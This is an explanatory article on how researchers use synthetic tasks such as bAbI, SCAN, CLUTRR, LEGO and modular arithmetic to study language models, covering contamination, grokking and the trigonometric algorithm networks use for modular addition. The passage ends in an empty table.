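# Synthetic tasks as testbeds for understanding language models

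## What synthetic tasks are and why researchers use them

In a synthetic task, a computer program generates the questions and answers by a known rule. Researchers use such tasks to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because controlling the data lets them know what information was available to a model when it gave an answer. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) traces the practice back to the XOR problem (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), which helped motivate neural networks decades ago.

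Addition is a simple example. A program draws two numbers at random, say 47 and 85, prints "47 + 85 =" as the question and computes 132 as the answer. The school method takes several steps: 7 and 5 make 12, so write 2 and carry 1, then add 4, 8 and the carried 1. Longer numbers need more steps, and the experimenter chooses their length.

The other example uses invented people. "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in 1962" are atomic facts, each a single stored relation. Answering "In what year was Ann's mother born?" requires chaining the two. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Beth is the bridge entity because she links the two facts but isn't named in the question. Written as a function, the answer is born(mother(Ann)). A program that invents a few thousand families can print every such question with its answer.

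### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over all positions i. The objective is the same whether the next token is a number such as "132" or a word such as "the".

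Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer includes attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes how much every earlier token matters and adds in a weighted mix of their vectors. A layer usually has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The rest of the layer transforms each vector separately. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces the probabilities for one next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

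That limit matters for both examples. If the model has to give Ann's mother's birth year as its very next token, it has to get from Ann to Beth and from Beth to 1962 inside the network. This is latent reasoning, which some papers call implicit reasoning. The model can instead write out first that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in 1962. These written steps are a chain of thought, and each token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass. Similarly, a model can write out the carries in a sum or go straight to the total.

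A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, so only the experimenter's data shapes it. A pretrained model has already been trained on large amounts of general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

Facts can reach a model by two routes. Training can store them in the weights, so that the model can name Ann's mother from the question alone. Or the user can state them in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. The route affects how hard a question is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum down. It failed on questions such as whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, where the date had to come from the weights, unless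 it first wrote the date out. (They repeated the check in May 2024; newer models may do better.)

Some questions use both routes. *Sorting through the noise* (Pandia and Ettinger, 2021) gave pretrained models the sentence "Sebastian lives in France" and had them complete a statement about the capital of Sebastian's country. The first hop is in the prompt and the second, from France to Paris, is in the weights. The models, which included BERT and GPT-2, all preferred Paris to the other capitals offered.

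### What a right answer leaves open

These models could have answered correctly without combining the two facts. The prompt had just mentioned France and then called for a capital, and "Paris" follows from those two cues whoever Sebastian is. So Pandia and Ettinger added distractors, such as a second person who lives in Indonesia. A single distractor of this related kind clearly lowered accuracy, even in the most resistant model. At least part of the earlier success had come from a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the task was meant to test.

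A model trained on the web may also have seen the question in its training data, which researchers call contamination. In Allen-Zhu and Li's Biden example, a model that answers correctly may have worked from the birth year, or it may have seen the same question, or a rewording about divisibility by 2, during training. Searching the training data for the exact sentence would not rule this out, because nobody can list all the rewordings.

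Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong evidence that a model had seen public test problems during training. They cut off each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, after 60% of its text and gave the fragment to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of 100 problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the texts and answered 2% correctly. With the same 60% cut, it completed a fifth of the problems from the 2024 edition of an American contest and none from the 2025 edition.

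Other researchers had by then reported that reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards some outputs over others, raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. To find out why, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator of arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, from 1 to 20 steps long, and trained Qwen on 700 five-step problems and on 700 ten-step ones. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from memorized answers. The cut-off problems are strong evidence that the test had leaked. The training comparison is somewhat weaker evidence about the rewards, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They cover a different subject, and their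 answers have so many decimals that the researchers had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one.

Still, the generator produced new problems, which no collected test can do. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so a randomly drawn sum of that size has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. A model trained on web text has been exposed to addition in general, though, and only training from scratch removes that exposure too.

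### Four tasks and what they isolate

The best-known early set of generated questions for text is bAbI, which Weston and colleagues released in 2015. They objected that each question in existing reading tests required several skills at once, so a failure could have many causes. They wrote a simulation in the style of a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up or drop them. The program turns the events into simple sentences and takes the answers from the state of the simulated world, so the right answer is never in doubt. Each of the twenty tasks tests one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a path. In the task with two supporting facts, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. John is the bridge entity, as Beth was in the earlier example.

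With 1,000 training questions per task, a standard recurrent network (which reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers) correctly answered 50% of the questions that needed one fact and 20% of those that needed two. A Memory Network, which stores the sentences and searches them, scored 100% on both, though its training data also marked which sentences mattered. An extended version still reached only 36% on path finding. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in scrambled English, because they reasoned that a system that learned only from the training examples should do about equally well on all three versions. They acknowledged that the vocabulary had only about 150 words and that the 95% pass mark was arbitrary, and they meant the tasks to complement real data rather than replace it. Researchers still use bAbI for its original purpose. *Balancing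 Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes its plain language as a way to separate reasoning from linguistic difficulty.

When a program builds the question, the experimenter knows the correct intermediate steps as well as the answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) generated small two-hop puzzles about who spends time with a student or a plumber, adding distractors so that superficial correlations wouldn't give away the answer. They had pretrained models write an explanation before each answer. They could check every explanation against the facts in the prompt with simple rules, whereas on ordinary text they had to do this by hand. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got 58.4% of the puzzles right, and 72.8% of its explanations were consistent with the prompt.

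SCAN shows how researchers can vary one property of the data while keeping everything else the same. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used it to test whether recurrent networks can recombine familiar parts the way people do. A person who learns a new verb, for example, can immediately understand it when it is followed by "twice". SCAN's grammar generates 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right" or "turn left twice", and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions. From one experiment to the next, Lake and Baroni change which commands they leave out of training.

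When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. These test cases are in-distribution, meaning they were built the same way as the training cases. Out-of-distribution cases differ from the training cases in a stated respect, and the networks did much worse on them. Networks trained on commands that take up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right when tested on commands that take 24 to 48. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. When training included "jump" only as a bare command, but the other verbs in all combinations, the best network correctly decoded 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump".

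Lake and Baroni then added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data, keeping "jump" at about a tenth of all training examples throughout. Eight different combinations brought accuracy to 38.3%, and thirty-two brought it to 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many more instances of it than a rule-follower would. Because the networks and datasets were small, Lake and Baroni could also train 180 network designs on each experiment, five times each from different random starting weights. Nobody trains a full-scale language model 900 times, but here the repetition showed that the failure on "jump" cannot be put down to one unlucky run.

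SCAN may not measure what its makers, Lake and Baroni, wanted it to. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on it does not necessarily require strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni took part in a follow-up study that criticized the original splits and instead tested new arrangements of familiar words. The study found considerably more evidence of systematic behavior but reached the same overall conclusion.

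*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) was designed with particular care to prevent shortcuts. It consists of short, generated stories about families, and the model has to work out how two people are related when the story doesn't say so. The program first builds a random family tree that obeys the rules of kinship. It picks one relation as the answer, works backwards through the rules to a chain of facts that imply it, and turns the chain into a story using paraphrases from a set of 6,016 written by crowd workers. It picks names at random from a list of 300, so no name can hint at a relation. The question is just a pair of people, because wording can give an answer away. Some combinations of rules appear only in the test stories.

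Accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer than those in training. Sinha and colleagues also trained a network that received the family facts directly as a graph, and on short chains it was nearly perfect, well ahead of every model that had to work from the stories. The text models could have been bad at kinship logic or at extracting facts from unfamiliar prose, and the generator made it possible to test these separately. When training and test stories used the same paraphrases but the logical combinations were still new, the text models nearly caught up, so most of their difficulty was with the language. Most of the text models did better when the stories contained irrelevant extra facts, perhaps because these revealed whether a character was a man or a woman, which the models may have used as a shortcut. CLUTRR is also still in use. *PBEBench* (2025) tested recent open models on its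 stories without any training on the task and found only a fairly narrow gap between models built for step-by-step reasoning and the rest.

LEGO, the most recent of the four, uses almost no language. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) argue that experiments on full-scale models give researchers little control over the data, which is gathered from many sources, so they reduce reasoning to chains of assignments. For example, "a = +1; b = −a; c = +b" implies that b and c are both −1. The clauses appear in shuffled order, and each one counts as one reasoning step, or hop. With ten clauses, there are well over a billion possible inputs.

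In one experiment, the models received twelve clauses in both training and testing but were trained to report only the first six values in the chain. The test could therefore require longer reasoning without a longer input. BERT, trained from scratch, did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh value. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. It applies the same layer repeatedly, which suits a problem that consists of one repeated step.

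A pretrained BERT also generalized much better than one that started from random weights. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so the advantage probably didn't come from knowing what these signs mean. Zhang and colleagues found that some attention heads in the pretrained model linked repeated occurrences of the same token, and others linked neighboring tokens. When they trained an untrained BERT on random data to imitate just these two patterns, it gained much of the same advantage. On this task, most of the benefit of pretraining seems to have come from useful attention patterns rather than from knowledge, which would be very hard to establish on ordinary text.

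LEGO had an unintended shortcut of its own. The last variable in a chain appears only once, so it is easy to spot, and its value is (−1)ᵐ, where m is the number of minus signs in the whole input. Models trained from scratch learned to predict this value before almost all the others, probably by counting minus signs. When training covered the first five values and the last one, the models did markedly worse on the values in between. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) later built mathematical theory on the task, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) examined the shortcuts again.

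### The kinds of study

Studies with synthetic tasks differ mainly in how much of the model's training history the experimenter controls. Researchers who train a small model from scratch control all of it, so they can study what a given design learns from given data, and when. Power and colleagues did this in 2022 with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In a network that small, researchers can also trace and alter the internal values to investigate which algorithm it uses to compute a sum.

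Researchers can teach a model facts about invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with made-up biographies, and then test whether it can use and combine facts it is known to have stored. If they cannot retrain a model, they can still give it generated questions and measure how its accuracy changes as they add digits, reasoning steps or distractors. Large training runs can test for transfer, meaning whether a prediction from a synthetic setting holds at full scale, but they are the rarest kind of study because they are the most expensive. Results from a small network trained only on sums may not transfer.

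## Modular arithmetic and delayed generalization

Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which five hours after nine is two. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder that a + b leaves on division by p. With p = 5, the whole addition table has 25 entries, five of which are missing here:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
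| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Anyone who knows the rule can fill the gaps. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Someone who had only memorized the 20 visible entries could not do this, so the hidden entries help distinguish knowing the rule from memorization. Because the table is finite, an experimenter can test a network on every entry it hasn't seen.

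### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables like this one, mostly with p = 97. Besides addition, they tried subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations of five objects. Each number or permutation had its own arbitrary token. The number 41, for example, was not split into digits, so the network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it. For each run, they trained the network on a random share of the equations and kept the rest for validation.

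The transformer had two layers with four attention heads each and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, with up to 512 equations per step. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the training data keeps increasing its size.

The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Power and colleagues trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy had barely moved after 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They named this effect grokking. The run is an extreme case, because they had switched off weight decay and allowed ten times the usual number of steps to show how late generalization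 can begin. But generalization was typically delayed for all the operations when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time.

The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For the permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Within a certain range, a network with less data still reached 100% validation accuracy but took longer, whereas less data normally lowers a network's final accuracy.

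Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried on the permutations, requiring less than half as much data as most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had to lie within a range spanning a factor of ten. For the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

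### Competition between two solutions

Training can still change a network after it answers every training question correctly. The loss on each correct token, −log p, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and a network becomes more confident when the raw scores behind its probabilities, called logits, grow further apart. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The two pressures together amount to minimizing

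L = L_answers + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) and α sets the strength of weight decay.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) derives the delay from this balance. Suppose a network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both answer the training questions correctly, one by memorizing the answers and the other by computing the rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the rule circuit is more efficient, the total loss falls as it grows and the memorizing circuit shrinks, even though training accuracy is already 100%. Validation accuracy rises once the rule circuit dominates, which happens late only if the rule circuit also develops more slowly than the memorizing one.

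They checked that these conditions are enough in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how strongly each table counted. The delay appeared when the general table was more efficient and slower to grow. The test loss never fell when they made that table less efficient, and it fell immediately when both tables grew at the same speed.

The explanation also predicts a critical training set size, below which memorizing is more efficient and above which the rule is. This is because a memorizing circuit has to store every added example, whereas a rule circuit already gets it right. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which fit no rule. In these networks, the weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples, while in networks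 that had learned the rule it stayed flat.

Their most surprising prediction was that grokking should be reversible. They trained a network on the full table until it made no errors, then continued training it on a small part of the same table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, even though the network had received no new or conflicting examples. They call this effect ungrokking. Final accuracy was also almost the same regardless of the strength of weight decay. They had predicted this because the strength should not affect which circuit is more efficient. They repeated the result on other tasks.

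They also looked for networks stuck between the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy (83% in one example). This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for such cases but didn't require them.

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that the two solutions can exist side by side. They trained two-layer networks without attention on half of a modular addition table, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network could reproduce the wrong answers and still be nearly perfect on equations it hadn't seen, using different neurons for each. The algorithm that such networks use for modular addition relies on periodic weights. Removing the neurons with the least periodic weights lowered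 accuracy on the wrong answers but left validation accuracy high, and removing the most periodic ones did the opposite. With enough weight decay, the memorizing neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true answer even where its training data contained a false one. Training accuracy then settled near 65% and validation accuracy at 100%.

The main weakness of Varma and colleagues' account is that it depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues' best-known run used none, and Doshi and colleagues also saw networks generalize without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that the training procedure itself may favor efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect, which would fit the finding that grokking takes longer with weaker weight decay. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also don't explain why the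 rule circuit develops more slowly or why the delay grows so steeply as the data shrinks.

### Weight norm and the length of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier proposed an explanation that does not rely on circuits. They trained networks with the weight norm fixed at different values and plotted the resulting losses against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, while the test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with too large a norm can therefore fit its training data almost at once while still generalizing badly. Because the training loss is flat at these large norms, only weight decay, or a weaker pressure of the same kind, moves the network toward the norm where test loss is lowest.

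The length of the delay follows from this. If weight decay is the only force left, the norm shrinks exponentially, w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt), where w₀ is the starting norm and γ the strength of the decay. Setting w(t) equal to the norm w_c at which the network generalizes gives

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

so halving the weight decay should double the delay. Liu and colleagues found this relation in a small network trained to imitate another network. The time to fit the training data was the same for all strengths of weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. The relation also held for a transformer on modular addition, over a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay.

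Most tasks don't show the effect with ordinary starting weights, but modular arithmetic does. Liu and colleagues trace this to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. If the vectors for the numbers are random, the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate pairs, but only on the order of p sums if the vectors lie in order along a line. A norm that suits the random vectors is therefore too large for the ordered ones. In their transformer, the norm rose while the network was overfitting, then dropped below its starting value as the network generalized.

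However, the starting weights can't fully explain grokking. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned the scale of the starting weights on modular addition and still observed it. Varma and colleagues likewise expect some other cause of slow learning on arithmetic tasks, although they consider the results in *Omnigrok* compatible with their own explanation. In both accounts, a penalty on large weights drives the late change, but they differ on what the network changes from and to. Evidence such as the separate neurons in the corrupted-data experiment favors the circuit account for modular addition.

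Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the timing argument into upper and lower bounds. According to their formula, the delay is proportional, up to a constant factor, to

(1/γ_eff) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

where θ_mem are the weights when the network has just memorized its training data, θ_post are the weights after it has generalized, and γ_eff is the rate at which the weights shrink. For plain gradient descent this rate is the learning rate times the weight decay. With a rate of 0.001 and a logarithm of about 2, both typical of their experiments, the delay should be on the order of 2,000 steps.

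They compared the formula with 293 training runs. The delay was inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it rose with the logarithm of the norm ratio (correlation 0.91). On sparse parity, where the network must decide whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contain an odd number of ones, the norm was larger after generalization than before. The theory predicts no delay in that case, and none of the 15 runs showed one. Other researchers have reported grokking on sparse parity, so the absence of a delay is specific to this setup. Plain gradient descent failed to generalize at settings where the more elaborate optimizer AdamW reliably produced grokking.

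Liu and colleagues had already derived the basic form of the law informally. Truong and colleagues add bounds and a much larger test. Their proof relies on an approximation that is strictly justified only for networks far wider than the ones they trained, and they defend it by noting that the norms closely followed the predicted curve. Two older observations are also hard to reconcile with the law. As weight decay approaches zero, the predicted delay becomes infinite, but Power and colleagues saw a network without weight decay generalize. And the size of the training set can affect the predicted delay only through the norms. The ratios that Truong and colleagues measured ran from 7.5 to 28.5, and the logarithms of these numbers differ by less than a factor of two. It is hard to see how such a small change could make the delay grow so steeply as the training set shrinks.

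### How much depends on the setup

If grokking depends on the balance between fitting data and keeping weights small, it should be possible to produce it on other tasks. Liu and colleagues did so on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training on 1,000 images instead of the usual 60,000 and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. The network quickly fitted the training images, but test accuracy improved much later. A recurrent network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, overfitted within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000, though less abruptly. A network that predicts a property of molecules, trained on 200 examples with tripled starting weights, showed a late drop in test loss. Neither of these two networks showed a delay when its weights started at the standard scale. With large training sets, the training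 and test losses on both tasks had similar shapes, which removed the mismatch behind the delay.

Liu and colleagues also removed delayed generalization in modular addition, where it had first appeared. They gave a transformer smaller starting weights and held its weight norm constant during training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalization in models that have no layers or circuits. One was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. It showed the delay from typical starting values, both on a simple classification task and on a parity task with 37 irrelevant inputs added to the three that mattered. Ordinary linear regression also showed the delay, but only in a contrived case with two training points, three misleading inputs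 and starting weights that heavily favored those inputs. The delay vanished in both models when the researchers removed the penalty on complexity.

They propose a more general mechanism, in which training lowers the sum of error and complexity. If complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not, a model finds a complex solution first, and the complexity penalty then moves it slowly toward a simple one. They mapped error and complexity directly for a Gaussian process with only two adjustable settings. Of three starting points, only the one near a complex, low-error solution led to delayed generalization. They did not find the spherical zone of good solutions that *Omnigrok* assumes, so the general idea seems better supported than that particular geometry.

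Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7 by adding between 10 and 40 random bits to each input of a small neural network. The extra bits carried no useful information but gave the network more ways to memorize, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

Grokking therefore also occurs outside transformers, arithmetic and even neural networks. Transformers trained on two-hop facts show it too. But long delays depend on having a training set close to the minimum size needed to generalize, a weak pressure toward simple solutions, or starting weights that are too large. The task mostly affects how dramatic the change looks. Liu and colleagues point out that on MNIST, a network with a mediocre representation of the images already reaches about 95% test accuracy, so there is little room for a late jump. On modular arithmetic, a network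 with a bad representation performs near chance, so its accuracy can rise much more.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

As of 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models, which are trained very differently from the networks in the arithmetic experiments. Those networks were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand equations, whereas a language model usually passes over its training text about once, so it has no fixed set of questions to learn and no matching set of held-out ones. Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect more gradual generalization in language models. A sharp jump requires a memorizing solution and a general one with nothing in between, but predicting text draws on many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that develop at different speeds.

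Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, redefined grokking as an improvement on benchmarks after the loss on related training text has settled. They examined ten checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized a certain amount of text in the same field, and mathematics and code required more memorized text than commonsense questions and chemistry.

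Li and colleagues then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions. In mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model fitted later. They call this local grokking because each group of data has its own timing.

"Memorized" has a different meaning here because, in a single pass, a text can have a low loss before the model has seen it, if the model has learned from similar texts. Li and colleagues recognize this and note that earlier studies might have counted it as generalization. They also grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy necessarily rises at about that time. The plots of matched groups are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The real evidence is the match between texts and questions, which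 depends on an automatic measure of similarity.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining caused the improvements, and that a definition based on training loss provides no unseen examples for comparison. They instead tested grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. From each sentence, they took the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, here "The mushroom went" or "The mushroom gone". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

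Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and checked them every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model. On five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs, depending on the pattern and the run. To test whether the sizes of the two groups could explain this gap, they divided the pairs at random 1,000 times while keeping the sizes the same. The random groups rarely produced such large gaps.

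The five patterns came from a strict selection among BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs. Most sets dropped out because the models learned them too early or not well enough, because no suitable phrase existed, or because too few pairs were exposed. Six remained, and Muckatira and colleagues dropped one because it showed no delay. Five out of six is still a consistent result, but it is weak evidence about the other 61. The random groups also don't rule out that exposed phrases contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. Because a pair counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, some phrases may have appeared only after the model was already getting the pair right.

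Both effects differ from the one in the arithmetic tables. Power and colleagues saw training accuracy stay near perfect and validation accuracy stay near random for about a hundred times as long as it took to fit the training set. The grammar models improve on both groups within the same short stretch of training, and they may have seen the grammatical rule in many other sentences. Muckatira and colleagues call their effect an analogue. Both studies support the more modest point that a language model's overall training loss doesn't show when a particular skill begins to extend to new cases.

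### What practical use has come of it

Most practical proposals aim to shorten the delay. Xu and colleagues began by observing that the embeddings matter. They trained a simple network on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113, using four different encodings of the numbers. When each number was an unrelated symbol, or a vector from one of OpenAI's general-purpose text models, the network showed a sharp delay. With binary digits it improved steadily, and with suitable sines and cosines it fitted the training data and generalized at the same time. Binary digits didn't help with modular multiplication, however, so a good encoding for one task may be useless for another.

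Their method, GrokTransfer, learns the encoding from the data. They train a small, weak model on the task until it generalizes at least partly, then use its embeddings to initialize a larger model. They analyze a task with 400 training examples, each with 80,000 input values, only two of which determine the answer. A network with 2,048 hidden units fits the examples by the fifth pass through the data but starts to generalize only around the eightieth. A network with three hidden units can never exceed 75% accuracy on this task. Even so, Xu and colleagues prove that its embeddings let a larger network generalize without the delay, although the proof relies on a pattern in the small network's weights that they measured but didn't derive. They also report that the method removes the delay on several algorithmic tasks, for transformers as well as simpler networks. These results are good evidence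 that the method works on tasks where the embedding is the main thing to learn, but they don't show that it would speed up the training of a language model.

Xu and colleagues point out that other ways of shortening the delay have drawbacks. Holding the weight norm constant can make training unstable. Starting from a model that has already generalized on another task requires extra data. Another method trains only the useful connections in a network, but finding them requires first training the same network until it generalizes.

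Truong and colleagues want to predict the delay before generalization so that researchers know how long to keep training. Their method estimates the delay once the model has memorized the training data, and over 60 runs the estimates were off by 34.6% on average. That is accurate enough to decide whether to wait for thousands of steps or hundreds of thousands, at least on tasks like those they studied.

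Li and colleagues propose a way to track generalization during pretraining without running benchmarks. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a text had settled, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through the experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Across the four subjects, the smoothness measure correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99, far more consistently than the training loss did. These figures come from a single model and at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not one explains the other. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could change the mix of training data once a skill has begun to generalize, but they have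 not tried this in a training run.

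## The algorithms that networks use to add

A network that fills in every missing entry of an addition table has learned some procedure, but its accuracy doesn't reveal which one. Researchers have to reconstruct the procedure from the network's weights and its activations, the values it computes between question and answer. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Addition suits it well because they can run a small network on every possible question and plot any internal value against the two numbers being added.

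Researchers look mainly at attention and at the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and adds a fixed pattern to the vector in proportion to the result.

### Correlation and intervention

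Suppose a neuron is active whenever the sum is even. That is a clue about the algorithm, but the rest of the network may not use the neuron. Researchers can settle this with a causal intervention, in which they change the neuron's value and see whether the answers change. A correlation can't settle it, because a neuron that varies with the two numbers being added will also correlate with many other quantities that depend on them.

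The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers set a component to zero or to its average over many questions, which removes its information about the current question. In activation patching, they run the network on two questions, such as 15 + 93 and 20 + 93, and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves toward the first sum, the activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the questions. Researchers can also replace a component with the formula they think describes it. This test is demanding because the network keeps working only if the formula captures what the later steps use.

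### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known reconstruction of a network's addition algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 113.

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, the frequency, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Attention and the MLP then combine the values for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

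cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this last step is only a weighted sum.

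Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. One step around the circle is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

This is the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction, so wrapping around needs no separate step. The candidates then score as follows:

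| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
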